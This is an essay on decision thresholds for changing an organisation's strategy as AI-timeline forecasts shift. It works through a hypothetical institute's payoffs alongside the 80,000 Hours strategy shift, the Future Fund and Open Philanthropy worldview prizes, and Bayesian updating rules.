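Suppose a review costs the example institute 1 unit, its plan goes wrong about once every four years, and a wrong plan loses 8 units a year. The institute should then review its plan once a year, for a total cost of about 2 units a year. Monthly reviews would raise that total to about 12. If the plan went wrong four times as often, the institute should review it every six months, and if reviews cost four times as much, every two years. The best review frequency rises with the square root of how often the plan goes wrong, so a change in the speed of AI progress calls for a proportionally smaller change in the frequency of reviews.

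The Tileworld scores can't be applied to a research organisation, because the two settings differ too much. The simulated agent had perfect information about its world, so it never mistook noise for a real change. It had no partners and no staff to retrain, and it could abandon a hole and lose only a few steps. In these respects, the experiments probably understate the case for keeping to a plan. On the other hand, the agent could always detect when its target had disappeared. A research institute may spend years on a problem that no longer matters without realising it, which is a reason to hold reviews even when no event has prompted one.

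### Escalation of commitment

Simulated agents also lack the pride that may lead people to defend a plan because they chose it. Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for the tendency to put more into a failing course of action.

Barry Staw ran the classic experiment in 1976, with 240 business students playing the part of a company's financial officer. Some chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, while the others learned that somebody else had made the choice. Staw then told some students in each group that the chosen division had performed well over the following years, and the rest that it had performed badly. He asked them all to divide another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had made the first choice and learned that it had gone badly gave the same division about $13 million on average. The other three groups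 gave it between $8 million and $10 million on average.

The students may have wanted to show they had been right, or they may have chosen the division because they believed in it and not changed their minds after one bad period. But belief should also have had an effect when the choice had gone well, and those students gave their division only a little more than students who had inherited a successful choice. The results therefore fit self-justification better. They do not show that giving more money to the failing division was a mistake, since extra research might have been what it needed.

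A 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles combined the results of more than three decades of research on escalation. People tended to escalate more when they were responsible for the original decision and when they had already spent more on it. The average effects were mostly small to moderate, so the tendency is real but far from universal. Much of the research used laboratory tasks in which nobody's career was at stake.

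This evidence complicates the case for stability. Treating a question as settled, investing for a long time and committing publicly all help an organisation carry out a good plan, but they also help it persist with a bad one. The organisation can check whether its reasons for continuing are about the future. "We have trained six people who can do this work" is a good reason because their training will still be useful next year, while "We have spent four years on this" only describes the past. It also helps to ask someone who had no part in the original decision, although that person will usually know less about the work.

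80,000 Hours has shown that it can abandon an expensive project. It spent $4.8 million on online advertisements and sponsored videos over two and a half years, and the results generally met its expectations. In 2025 a new analysis suggested that the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users cheaply enough, so 80,000 Hours decided to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. But an advertising channel is much easier to give up than a strategy the organisation is publicly known for.

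### The test of 80,000 Hours

The 2025 decision changed 80,000 Hours' work a lot, but its beliefs less. It had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but only about 12 of the 38 main podcast episodes it counted for 2024 were about AI. It now expected to raise that share to about 80%, and to do little or no new research on careers in other fields. Its 2026 strategy describes the AI it has in mind as able to do the most economically valuable cognitive tasks, such as scientific research and running businesses.

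80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) gives three main reasons for the shift. AGI might arrive much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. Governments and companies had not yet settled the laws and norms for AGI. 80,000 Hours was in a good position to help more people influence them.

The announcement calls this "our default strategic direction" and sets "a reasonably high threshold" for changing it, but doesn't say how high. 80,000 Hours was planning to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong, and the announcement gives two examples of what might prompt a review: new information about the path of AI and about the organisation's own ability to have an impact. The specific goals were for 2025 only, while the strategy was to last for the foreseeable future. This is close to what Bratman recommends, a stable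 general direction with more flexible plans within it.

Within a year, 80,000 Hours changed its timeline but kept its strategy. Until January 2026, its page described AGI by 2030 as plausible. It then changed this to "within the next decade". In a note, it explained that it still considered arrival by 2030 plausible but now thought arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely, and it gave neither period a probability above one half.

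This seems consistent to me, because none of the three reasons required AGI to arrive by 2030. Laws and norms would still be unsettled for some time, and people who changed careers would have longer to become useful before AGI arrived. A delay of a few years might affect how 80,000 Hours divided its effort between helping experienced people find jobs immediately and introducing students to the subject, but it gave little reason to go back to covering every cause.

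Consistency also requires an organisation to treat evidence for and against its view alike. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours cited the Metaculus forecast, then at about 2030, as support for its view. A commenter objected that an AI system could meet that question's criteria by passing a few tests and assembling a model car, and still be far from able to replace any human knowledge worker. Niel Bowerman, the chief executive, agreed that the forecast was a mediocre proxy and said he had included it mainly to show how far opinion had moved. When the same forecast moved to late 2033, 80,000 Hours could not fairly ignore it, and the new wording suggests that its view moved in the same direction.

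By July 2026 Wiblin's timeline was shorter again, and in November the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. If 80,000 Hours had returned to its old strategy in January, it would have faced strong pressure to change back within the year. Nobody could have known this in January, so it does not prove that the decision not to return was right, but it shows how an organisation can lose by reacting to each swing in timelines.

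The new wording is harder to test. Anyone can check in 2030 whether AGI has arrived, whereas "within the next decade" has no fixed end, and a reader in 2028 could take it to mean 2038. 80,000 Hours (2026) says in the strategy it published in May that such AI is likely by 2040, but explains in a footnote that this is deliberately conservative, to keep the document from going out of date, and is not its current forecast. A durable statement suits a default plan, but it gives outsiders no date whose passing would count against the plan. That makes it harder for them to tell whether an organisation has good reasons for keeping its plan or is just being stubborn.

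Critics raised a related worry in 2025. One asked whether 80,000 Hours would lose credibility for years if AI stalled at a level that was impressive but clearly not transformative. Arden Koehler, who works on its website, agreed that its reputation might suffer. She replied that this would probably be bad for its impact but good for the world, and that she would still be glad it had stated its views, with their uncertainty, when it held them. Messinger accepted that many people would have to admit they had been wrong, but did not want to hide what the organisation believed to protect its reputation. Another commenter asked why nobody counted the credibility it would gain by being right.

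These replies answer the criticism that 80,000 Hours should have kept quiet. They are less helpful on what it should do if AI progress stalls, when the people judging the strategy will be those who staked their reputations on it. Staw's students put in more money in that situation. AI progress has not stalled so far, so nobody has yet seen how 80,000 Hours would respond.

A published list of warning signs would help, but 80,000 Hours does not seem to have produced one as of December 2026. Cody Fenwick, another member of staff, came closest in the original discussion, where he said the organisation would assess how well it was performing, whether the strategy had unexpected downsides, and whether developments in the world matched its expectations. In its 2026 strategy, 80,000 Hours says only that its work would change if it no longer considered AI the most pressing problem. One critic had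 hoped for a reversal after a year or two, but 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that it had grown to 50 staff while pursuing the same strategy.

Koehler has acknowledged how hard it is to stay open to changing plans while pursuing the current plan with enough focus to be effective. 80,000 Hours may well have an internal list of signs that its plan should change. If so, its staff can use the list to catch their own mistakes, but the student groups that had to rearrange their courses in 2025 still cannot foresee the next change.

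## How strong the case for change must be

80,000 Hours announced in 2025 that it would need strong reasons to change its strategy again, but it didn't say how strong. An organisation that can put rough values on its options can calculate an answer. For the example institute, let p be the chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. The two programmes are then worth:

- Foundational: 10p + 100(1 − p) = 100 − 90p
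- Applied: 70p + 40(1 − p) = 40 + 30p

Applied work is ahead by the difference, 120p − 60. This is zero when p is 50%, and each programme is then worth 55. So 50% is the institute's break-even belief. If it were starting from nothing, it should choose foundational work when p is below 50% and applied work when p is above 50%.

But the institute already runs the foundational programme and would lose 12 units by leaving it. It should switch only when 120p − 60 is more than 12, which happens when p is above 60%. If it switches and would lose another 12 units by going back, it should return only when foundational work is ahead by more than 12, which happens when p falls below 40%.

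The range from 40% to 60% is a band of inaction, in which the institute should keep the plan it already has. If its estimate rises from 30% to 65% and then falls to 45%, it should switch to applied work during the rise and continue that work after the fall, although a new institute at 45% should choose foundational work. Economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

Each extra unit lost in switching moves the threshold by 1/120, or about 0.8 percentage points, so an institute that would lose 24 units should not switch until its estimate reaches 70%. The loss may also depend on the direction of the switch. An institute might easily move its theorists to applied projects but struggle to hire theorists again afterwards. If it would lose 12 units by leaving foundational work and 24 by returning, the band would run from 30% to 60%.

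### Why waiting can be better than switching

In the example so far, the institute has had to decide now or never, but it could also wait a year and decide with better information. The economist Avinash Dixit studied a firm with this choice in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989). The firm can enter or leave a market where the price moves at random, and it cannot recover the cost of either move. A simple calculation implies that the firm should enter once the price covers its running costs plus the interest on its entry cost, and leave once the price falls below its running costs minus the interest on its exit cost. These two prices correspond to the institute's 60% and 40%.

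Dixit found that the firm should wait for a higher price before entering and tolerate a lower one before leaving. A firm outside the market can always enter later, but it gives up that choice when it enters, so the gain from entering has to be large enough to make up for losing the choice. The same is true of leaving. Even small sunk costs produced a wide range of prices at which the firm should neither enter nor leave.

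The institute is in a similar position if it expects its beliefs to change. Suppose it now thinks early arrival is 62% likely, expects next year's news to move that estimate to either 52% or 72% with equal probability, and would lose nothing by waiting a year. Switching now gains 120 × 0.62 − 60 − 12, or 2.4 units. If the institute waits, it will gain 14.4 units by switching if the estimate rises to 72%, and nothing by keeping its current plan if the estimate falls to 52%, for an average of 7.2. It should therefore wait, even though switching now is better than never switching.

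On these assumptions the threshold rises from 60% to 70%, because at 70% even bad news would only lower the institute's estimate to 60%, where it would have no reason to regret the move. If it expected the news to move its estimate by only 2 points, the threshold would be 62%. The institute therefore needs a stronger case for switching when it expects to learn more in the coming year.

Many firms seem to behave this way. Dixit observed in *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992) that they invest only when prices are well above long-run average cost, and that they often operate at a loss for long periods before leaving the market. In simulations for *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), it was sometimes best to wait until a project's benefits were double its cost.

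The size of the effect depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* confirms that larger sunk costs tend to widen the band, but finds that the effect of greater volatility varies by setting. When shocks last longer, well-established firms become more likely to leave. An institute likewise has more reason to act on a change that will probably last than on one that may fade within months.

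### Why a deadline can reverse this

Dixit's firm can enter next year on much the same terms. The institute may not be able to, because applied work that starts a year late has less time to help if AI comes early. Suppose the institute now puts 65% on early arrival. If it has to choose once and for all, its options are worth:

- Switch now: 40 + 30 × 0.65 − 12 = 47.5
- Stay: 100 − 90 × 0.65 = 41.5

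Now suppose that it will learn for certain in a year whether AI is coming early. Real signals are never this good, and an imperfect one would be worth less. If the answer is "late", the institute keeps its foundational programme, worth 100. If the answer is "early", it can pay 12 to start an applied programme that has lost a year. Waiting is then worth one of two amounts, depending on how much good the late programme can still do:

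- Late applied programme worth 50: 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × (50 − 12) = 59.7
- Late applied programme worth 20: 0.35 × 100 + 0.65 × 10 = 41.5

In the first case the institute should wait, because waiting would give it 59.7 units and switching now would give it 47.5. In the second case it should switch now. If it waited and learned that AI was coming early, switching would no longer be worthwhile, because it would yield only 8 units (20 − 12) while the foundational programme would still yield 10. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before deciding. Here it is zero, because nothing the institute could learn would change what it does.

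The institute may also be able to switch now and come back later. If it learns after a year that AI is coming late, it pays a further 12 to return to foundational work. What it gets then depends on how much damage the interruption has done:

- Foundational programme keeps its full value of 100: 0.65 × 70 + 0.35 × (100 − 12) − 12 = 64.3
- Interruption cuts it to 60: 0.65 × 70 + 0.35 × (60 − 12) − 12 = 50.3

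If foundational work survives the interruption intact, the institute should switch now, because 64.3 is more than it could get by waiting in either case. If the interruption cuts its value to 60, the institute should switch now only if applied work can't wait.

The same comparison gives a threshold for each combination. For example, if late applied work is worth 50, waiting is worth 100 − 62p. If foundational work also keeps its full value, switching now is worth 76 − 18p. The two are equal when p is 24/44, or about 55%.

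| | Late applied work worth 50 | Late applied work worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational work keeps its value of 100 | 55% | 33% |
| Interruption cuts foundational work to 60 | 76% | 57% |

The threshold for switching ranges from 33% to 76% across the four cases, depending on which programme suffers more from interruption. The institute's original payoffs and switching cost are the same in all four. If applied work can't wait but foundational work can, the institute should begin applied work even if it thinks AI is almost twice as likely to arrive late as early. If foundational work suffers more from interruption, the institute should continue it until it is fairly sure that AI will arrive early.

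A real institute would have to ask its staff which case it is in. If its senior theorists would take permanent jobs elsewhere, interrupting their work would do lasting damage. If an AI company is choosing its outside research partners this year, the applied programme may lose most of its value by starting next year. The institute may also be able to change which case it is in, for instance by keeping a few theorists on during the switch so that it can resume their work later.

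A long payoff delay can also weaken the case for waiting. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modelled investments that take time to produce anything. When the delay was short, uncertainty discouraged investment, but when it was long enough, a moderate increase in uncertainty encouraged it. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* describes a case with a long delay and no discounting of the future, in which a firm should invest exactly as it would without uncertainty. A firm that waits for good news and then takes years to build may finish too late to benefit. An institute considering a return to foundational work, which has a five-year payoff delay, has a similar reason not to wait too long.

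Waiting also helps only if the information will arrive anyway. Helen Weeds (1999) points out in *'Reverse Hysteresis'* that uncertainty tends to encourage investment when a firm can learn about a project only by investing in it. The institute will hear about AI progress whatever it does, but it can't find out whether its theorists are good at applied work until some of them try it. A small pilot project may therefore be worthwhile long before the institute's beliefs reach the threshold for a full switch.

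Weeds's main result is that a firm should sometimes abandon a research project it still expects to be profitable. If the firm made its discovery now, it would have to sell at today's low price, so it may do better to stop and resume when the price recovers. This holds only when sunk costs are small and the discovery is likely to come quickly. The argument matters less to an institute that publishes for free, because a finding that comes early is usually still useful later.

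### The Future Fund's published thresholds

The Future Fund, which gave away money from FTX and had AI among its top priorities, published the changes in belief that would significantly alter its thinking. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead and colleagues (2022) offered $500,000 for new analysis that moved one of the fund's probabilities about AGI to a stated threshold, and $1.5 million for some larger changes. They defined AGI as AI that transforms the world as much as programs that could do any human's job for $25 an hour or less.

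| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 prize | $1.5 million prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humans lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of their potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |

The probabilities were Beckstead's own and did not necessarily reflect the views of the rest of the team. He and his colleagues rewarded only large changes, mainly because these would be easier to recognise and have clearer consequences for the fund's work. They also thought that fewer people were aiming for changes of this size and that the potential benefit was higher.

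Each lower threshold is about half the fund's own figure, and each upper one is a little more than double it, so the team seems to have chosen round proportions. A calculation like the example institute's would have shown which grants the team would stop making at 10% or start making at 45%, but it did not publish one.

Commenters on Beckstead's announcement raised several problems with the scheme. One pointed out that if two essays each moved the fund halfway to a threshold, perhaps only the second would win anything. Someone who knew of evidence on both sides would also have a reason to present only one side. This commenter suggested paying for every change in proportion to its size.

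Another replied that small changes are worth much less than their size suggests. Suppose a funder thinks early and late arrival equally likely and splits its money equally between them. If its belief shifts by 1 percentage point, it should move about 1% of its money, which will then do about 1% more good. If its belief shifts by 10 points, it should move about 10% of its money, which will do about 10% more good. A change ten times as large is therefore about a hundred times as valuable. The example assumes a particular form of diminishing returns to spending, but the pattern holds more widely for small changes.

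This is a good argument for paying much more for large changes, but not for paying nothing for small ones. A fund that makes many grants can move its money a little at a time. A sharp threshold therefore suits the example institute, which has only one main programme, better than it suited the Future Fund. News that raises the institute's estimate from 30% to 59% gives it no immediate reason to change what it does, while news that raises it to 70% makes switching worth 12 units.

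Readers also objected that the thresholds covered only probabilities. Beckstead and colleagues had said that they might be right about the importance of AI but focusing on the wrong aspects of it, yet an essay showing this could not win a main prize. One reader argued that a tenfold change in the estimated cost of making AI safe would affect the value of the fund's grants as much as a tenfold change in the chance of catastrophe, and would probably be easier to argue for. Beckstead replied that the prize was an experiment and the team had started with something it could explain and judge fairly cleanly.

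The judging attracted more criticism. The fund's staff would decide whether an essay had changed their minds, because they wanted to learn as much as possible about their own views. They acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit to a mistake. As a check, they planned to have some entries reviewed by a panel of superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting shorter-term events. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused one of the largest prizes, the entrant could still receive $200,000.

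But the fund did not promise to read every entry, and planned to rely partly on people it trusted to point out good ones. Critics replied that those people mostly shared the fund's views. One critic listed earlier reviews by outside experts who had disagreed with reports the fund relied on, and said that more experts might enter if they knew why these reviews had not changed the fund's views. The example institute would face the same difficulty if the staff who run its foundational programme had to decide whether the evidence against the programme was strong enough.

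Nobody found out how well the scheme would have worked, because FTX collapsed before the deadline for entries and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote in a personal capacity that the prizes would very probably never be paid.

The fund initially put the chance by 2043 at 20% and expected to think very differently if its estimate reached 45%. Many forecasters have since moved well past that threshold. Ord's median of 2038, which is fairly cautious by the standards of 2026, implies a chance of more than 50% by 2043.

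### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), another funder of work on AI risk, took up the idea with its own contest. Jason Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, allowed people to enter work they had published since the Future Fund announced its prize. The contest's two questions were the chance of AGI by 2043 and the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrived by 2070, and its six prizes totalled $225,000.

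This time the rules, published by Open Philanthropy (2023), set no thresholds. Judges gave two thirds of the weight to how far an essay changed their beliefs and one third to how well it clarified the underlying concepts. An essay could also do well by changing the shape of a judge's probability distribution, even if the central estimate stayed the same. The organisers promised to screen every entry, which addressed one of the complaints about the Future Fund.

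The judges' estimates ranged from about 10% to about 45% for the chance of AGI by 2043, and from about 5% to about 50% for the chance of catastrophe. The AGI range runs from the Future Fund's lower threshold to its upper one, so the judges disagreed with each other by more than the change the Future Fund thought would significantly alter its thinking. An organisation can't use a threshold until it has decided whose probability counts, or how to combine several.

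The contest received 135 submissions. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, warned that the judges did not accept every argument in the winning essays, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen others. One of the two first prizes went to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, who argued that financial markets were not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years. Open Philanthropy considered a forecasting tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute the best recent challenge to its views on AI, and separately awarded the institute $75,000 for it.

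When a reader asked how much the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that the organisation did not have a single view on these questions. He said the winning entries had not collectively moved the views of even the staff who served as judges "a ton". Most winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges, but he thought this was natural in a contest that sought challenges to their beliefs. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers couldn't tell which arguments the judges had found useful, so he expected most of the effort to be wasted.

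The judges may have changed their views so little because they already knew the best arguments, or because they were hard to persuade. Neither the announcement nor Schukraft's reply gives any judge's probabilities before and after the contest. Together with a threshold for changing a decision, those figures would have shown whether any judge had come close to it, though not which explanation was right.

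### Whether exact thresholds are spurious

Some philosophers would object to all these thresholds because they attach exact numbers to vague beliefs. A commenter on Beckstead's post quoted three reviews of a report on when AGI might arrive, two of which raised this objection. Hájek and Strasser criticised the report's final figure of 7.3% because the question was vague and some of the inputs were arbitrary. They preferred a wider range, and mentioned the stronger view that evidence of this kind can't justify any exact probability. Halpern was uncomfortable with representing the uncertainty by a single set of probabilities.

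Beckstead's figures were the odds at which he would be about equally willing to bet for or against each claim, and he had not claimed that they were scientifically precise. Someone can be willing to bet at 20% today and at 30% tomorrow without having learned much in between.

The events can also be vaguely defined. One reader planned to argue that AI would probably play some part in causing any future nuclear war. That argument might have satisfied the fund's wording about catastrophe, but the fund would have learned little from it about whether humans could control AI.

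The example institute's threshold is also less exact than it looks. In the simple case where the institute chooses once and for all, misjudging one of the four payoffs or the switching cost by a factor of two could put the correct threshold anywhere from 31% to 85%. Halving the value of foundational work when AI comes late lowers the threshold to 31%, and halving the value of applied work when AI comes early raises it to 85%. Halving or doubling the switching cost only moves it to 55% or 70%.

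The calculation is still useful. At its current estimate of 30%, the institute should continue its foundational work even if any one of these numbers is wrong by a factor of two. Above 85%, it should switch in all of these cases. At 65%, the right choice depends on the payoffs, so the institute would learn more by studying what its two programmes can achieve than by refining its estimate of the switching cost.

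People who reject exact probabilities can also use a threshold. Suppose the institute will say only that the chance of early arrival is between 45% and 70%. Switching would lose it 18 units if the chance is 45% and gain it 12 if the chance is 70%. One cautious rule is to change plans only if the new plan is better across the whole range, so the institute would keep its current plan until the lower end passed 60%. But this rule always favours the existing plan, and it would give a new institute with the same beliefs no answer.

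Defenders of thresholds can also reply that an organisation has a threshold even if it refuses to state one. The institute would keep its plan at 30% and would surely change it at 95%, so it must switch at some point in between. This is true of the institute's behaviour, since its staff have to work on one programme or the other in the meantime. But that point may vary with who is making the decision, and the reply does not show that the institute should commit to an exact figure. If it announced a threshold of 60%, people who wanted a particular outcome might adjust their estimates to 59% or 61%.

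A rough range, such as 55% to 70%, would leave less room for this and still let other people look for mistakes. The Future Fund published its thresholds, which allowed readers to notice that they left out the cost of solving the problem.

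## How far new evidence should move a plan

The example institute puts 30% on transformative AI arriving within five years. It should leave its foundational programme only if that estimate passes 60%, above which the gain from applied work exceeds what the institute would lose by switching. Whether a piece of news should raise the estimate that far depends on how much more likely the news was if AI is arriving within five years than if it is arriving later.

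Suppose the institute watches for a leading AI company to report, before the end of next year, that AI systems do most of its research without human direction. The institute puts the probability of such a report at 80% if arrival is early and 20% if arrival is late. The report would be a signal, an observation more likely under one view of the future than under another. Its likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 20%, or 4.

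The institute updates its belief by multiplying the odds of early arrival by the likelihood ratio. Its odds are now 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. If the signal appears, the odds become 12 to 7, a probability of 12/19, or about 63%. If the year ends without it, the ratio is 20% divided by 80%, or 1/4, and the odds become 3 to 28, a probability of about 10%.

### What a signal is worth

The signal would take the institute just past its threshold, so watching for it has some value:

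- Chance of seeing the signal: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38
- Gain from switching if it appears: 120 × 0.632 − 60 − 12 = 3.8
- Value of watching: 0.38 × 3.8 = 1.4 units

If the signal doesn't appear, the institute keeps its current plan and gains nothing. The calculation assumes that it loses nothing by waiting for the answer. Even perfect knowledge of whether AI was coming early would be worth only 14.4 units, because the institute would have a 30% chance of gaining 48 units by switching plans.

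Suppose a weaker signal has a 60% chance of appearing if arrival is early and a 30% chance if it is late. Its likelihood ratio is 2, so seeing it would raise the odds of early arrival to 6 to 7, or a probability of about 46%. Not seeing it would lower the probability to about 20%. The institute would keep its foundational programme in both cases, so the signal has no value for this decision.

If the institute's estimate is 30%, a single signal needs a likelihood ratio of at least 3.5 to raise it to 60%. If the estimate is 50%, a ratio of 1.5 is enough. The weaker signal would then raise the estimate to 67%, and watching for it would be worth 3.6 units. An institute close to its threshold therefore has reason to follow news that it could safely have ignored a year earlier.

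The value of information can't be negative in these examples, because the institute is free to ignore what it learns. I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967, showing that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell traces the argument in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024) back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that Good's theorem may be false, and that the right advice is to "make your act depend on the answer to a question". The institute can follow this advice by writing down, before it pays for a survey or forecast, which programme it would run after each possible result. If the same programme follows every result, it should spend the money on something else.

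These values are sensitive to the guessed chances of seeing a signal. If the true chances of seeing the stronger signal were 70% and 25%, its likelihood ratio would be 2.8. It would then raise the estimate only to 55%, and watching for it would also have no value for the decision.

### Conservation of expected evidence

The institute's two possible later beliefs, weighted by their chances, average out to its present one:

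0.38 × 63.2% + 0.62 × 9.7% = 24% + 6% = 30%

For any signal, the probability of early arrival is the sum of the probability of early arrival with the signal and the probability of early arrival without it. An observation only lets us learn whether the signal is present. If seeing the signal would raise the probability of early arrival, not seeing it must lower that probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and reasoning, calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

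Yudkowsky's example of breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. The court took fear as proof of guilt, but it also took a lack of fear as proof, on the grounds that witches typically pretend to be innocent. An institute could treat impressive new models as evidence of early arrival, or treat a lack of them as evidence that companies were hiding their progress, but it would make the same mistake as the court if it did both.

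Joe Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, discusses people who become much more worried each time a company releases a better model. Their added worry makes sense if the model surprised them. But if they had expected a model that good, and knew how they would react to it, they should have been more worried already.

The rule also limits how much anyone can expect a belief to grow. Nobody should think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability for something will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Carlsmith found that he had made this kind of mistake. In a report on AI risk, he put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5% and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% once such systems existed. He expected to be far more frightened than that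 if he faced machines that could outdo humans at science, strategy and persuasion. He more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it.

The example institute can check its own estimates in the same way. If its director thinks there is a 70% chance that in two years the staff will give at least a 60% chance of arrival by the end of 2031, its current estimate for arrival by then should be at least 0.7 × 60%, or 42%.

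### What the rule allows

*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) explains why a rational forecaster can sometimes predict which way a belief will move. Only the average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by their probability, has to equal the present one. The institute should think it 62% likely that its estimate will fall over the next year, because it probably won't see the signal. A smaller chance of a larger rise balances the likely fall.

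Someone can even expect to become more worried about something that probably won't happen. Carlsmith gives an example he owes to the AI risk researcher Katja Grace. A boat is heading down a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall, and any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. A mile before the possible drop, they will find out whether there is a waterfall. There probably is, in which case their risk will rise to 10%. In the same way, a person who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe may grow more worried as it approaches. But learning of the waterfall should raise the passengers' estimate by only 2 percentage points. If their estimate rises to 50%, either they have learned something else or their first estimate was too low.

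The argument also assumes that the later belief will be the better one. Someone with a fear of flying can predict that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but this gives them no reason to think it more likely now. Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self on AI because he will have seen more by then. The director of the example institute must likewise judge whether to trust the urgency that follows each impressive release. If it is a sound response to evidence the director expects, the institute's estimate should already reflect it, but if it is only excitement, it should not change the estimate before or after the release.

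The rule is also not a reason to keep an old estimate. An institute that said 5% last year and now finds good reasons for 40% should say 40%, even though last year it should have thought such a rise very unlikely. Carlsmith recommends just saying "oops" in such cases.

### Probabilities, medians and years remaining

The rule applies to the probability of a fixed claim, such as arrival by the end of 2031. "Within five years" is a different claim each year, so an institute that wants to check its consistency has to name a date.

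The rule doesn't apply to a median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2050, and will learn next year which is right. The median is now 2030. Next year it will be either 2030 or 2050, with a probability-weighted average of 2038. The forecaster can therefore expect the median to shift later by an average of eight years, without having made any mistake.

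The mean arrival date does follow the rule, and in this example it is 2038 both before and after. But forecasters rarely give a mean for AI, because a small chance of arrival in the very distant future can dominate it. The expected number of years remaining should also change predictably, falling by one each year.

Lewis points out that the long right tail of most date forecasts makes their changes partly predictable. Most of the time, new evidence will move such a forecast gradually towards the most likely outcome, but occasionally it will make the expected date much later. A run of small changes that all bring the expected date closer may therefore be rational.

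### When beliefs move too much

A belief that keeps changing direction is more suspicious than one that moves steadily in one direction. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a test for this that doesn't require knowing what news caused each change. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement must equal the expected reduction in uncertainty.

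This follows from the conservation of expected evidence. When a belief moves from p to q, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The average value of q is p, so the right-hand side averages zero. For the institute's stronger signal, for example, the expected movement is 0.38 × 0.332² + 0.62 × 0.203², or 0.067. The institute's uncertainty is 0.21 now and will average 0.143 at the end of the year, which is also a fall of 0.067.

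If a forecaster follows a question until the answer is known, no uncertainty is left at the end, so the expected movement over the whole period is p(1 − p), where p is the starting estimate. The institute starts at 30%, so its expected movement is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. Suppose its estimate rises to 50%, falls back to 30%, and then repeats both changes. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, so each change adds 0.2², or 0.04, and the total is 0.16. The institute's estimate has then made about three quarters of the movement expected before the answer is known, but the institute is as uncertain as when it began.

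A rational forecaster could easily do this, even though it looks bad. The chance of going from 30% to 50% can be as high as 30/50, or 60%, and the chance of then falling back to 30% can be as high as 50/70, or 71%. Two full cycles can therefore have a probability of up to 18%. Ten cycles could have a probability of at most about one in 5,000, so an institute whose estimate swung that often should suspect its own reasoning. But Augenblick and Rabin's limit for a single path is very loose, because it has to allow for every possible pattern of evidence. For a belief that starts at 30%, the limit puts the probability below 5% only when total movement exceeds about 2.5, which would take more than 60 moves of 20 percentage points.

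The test works better with many forecasts. In the working version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) applied it to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much in one half of the year tended to do so in the other, which suggests a lasting habit. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain the result. Forecasts from a baseball website's algorithm moved about 7% too little, and prices on a betting exchange moved about 5% too much.

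The forecasters were volunteers whose pay did not depend on accuracy, so the result may overstate the problem among people with more at stake. Still, it is another reason to keep a default plan when opinion shifts only slightly.

An organisation would struggle to run the test on its own beliefs about AI. Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it only where total movement is at least 3, which would take about 15 questions like the institute's, each followed until the answer was known. The organisation's estimates on 15 questions about AI would also tend to move together in response to the same news.

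The test doesn't work on a published series of expected dates either. Augenblick and Rabin proved that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be highly likely for a rational forecaster, unless we know something about how uncertain that forecaster was. The dates alone therefore can't show whether the Metaculus forecasters overreacted when they pushed back their AGI forecast in 2025.

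### Counting the same evidence twice

A forecaster who treats related signals as independent can end up far too confident, even after responding correctly to each one. Suppose the company's report appears, and a week later a second company makes a similar announcement. If the two were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 4, the institute's odds would rise from 3:7 to 48:7, a probability of 87%. At 87%, the institute should switch to applied work even if it had misjudged any one of its payoffs by a factor of two.

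Companies copy each other's methods and compete for the same publicity, so one company's report makes a similar report from another more likely. After the first report, the second might have been 95% likely if AI is coming early and 90% likely if it is coming late. That likelihood ratio of only 1.06 raises the estimated probability that AI is coming early from 63% to 64%. The institute should weigh a second signal by how surprising it would be to someone who already knows about the first.

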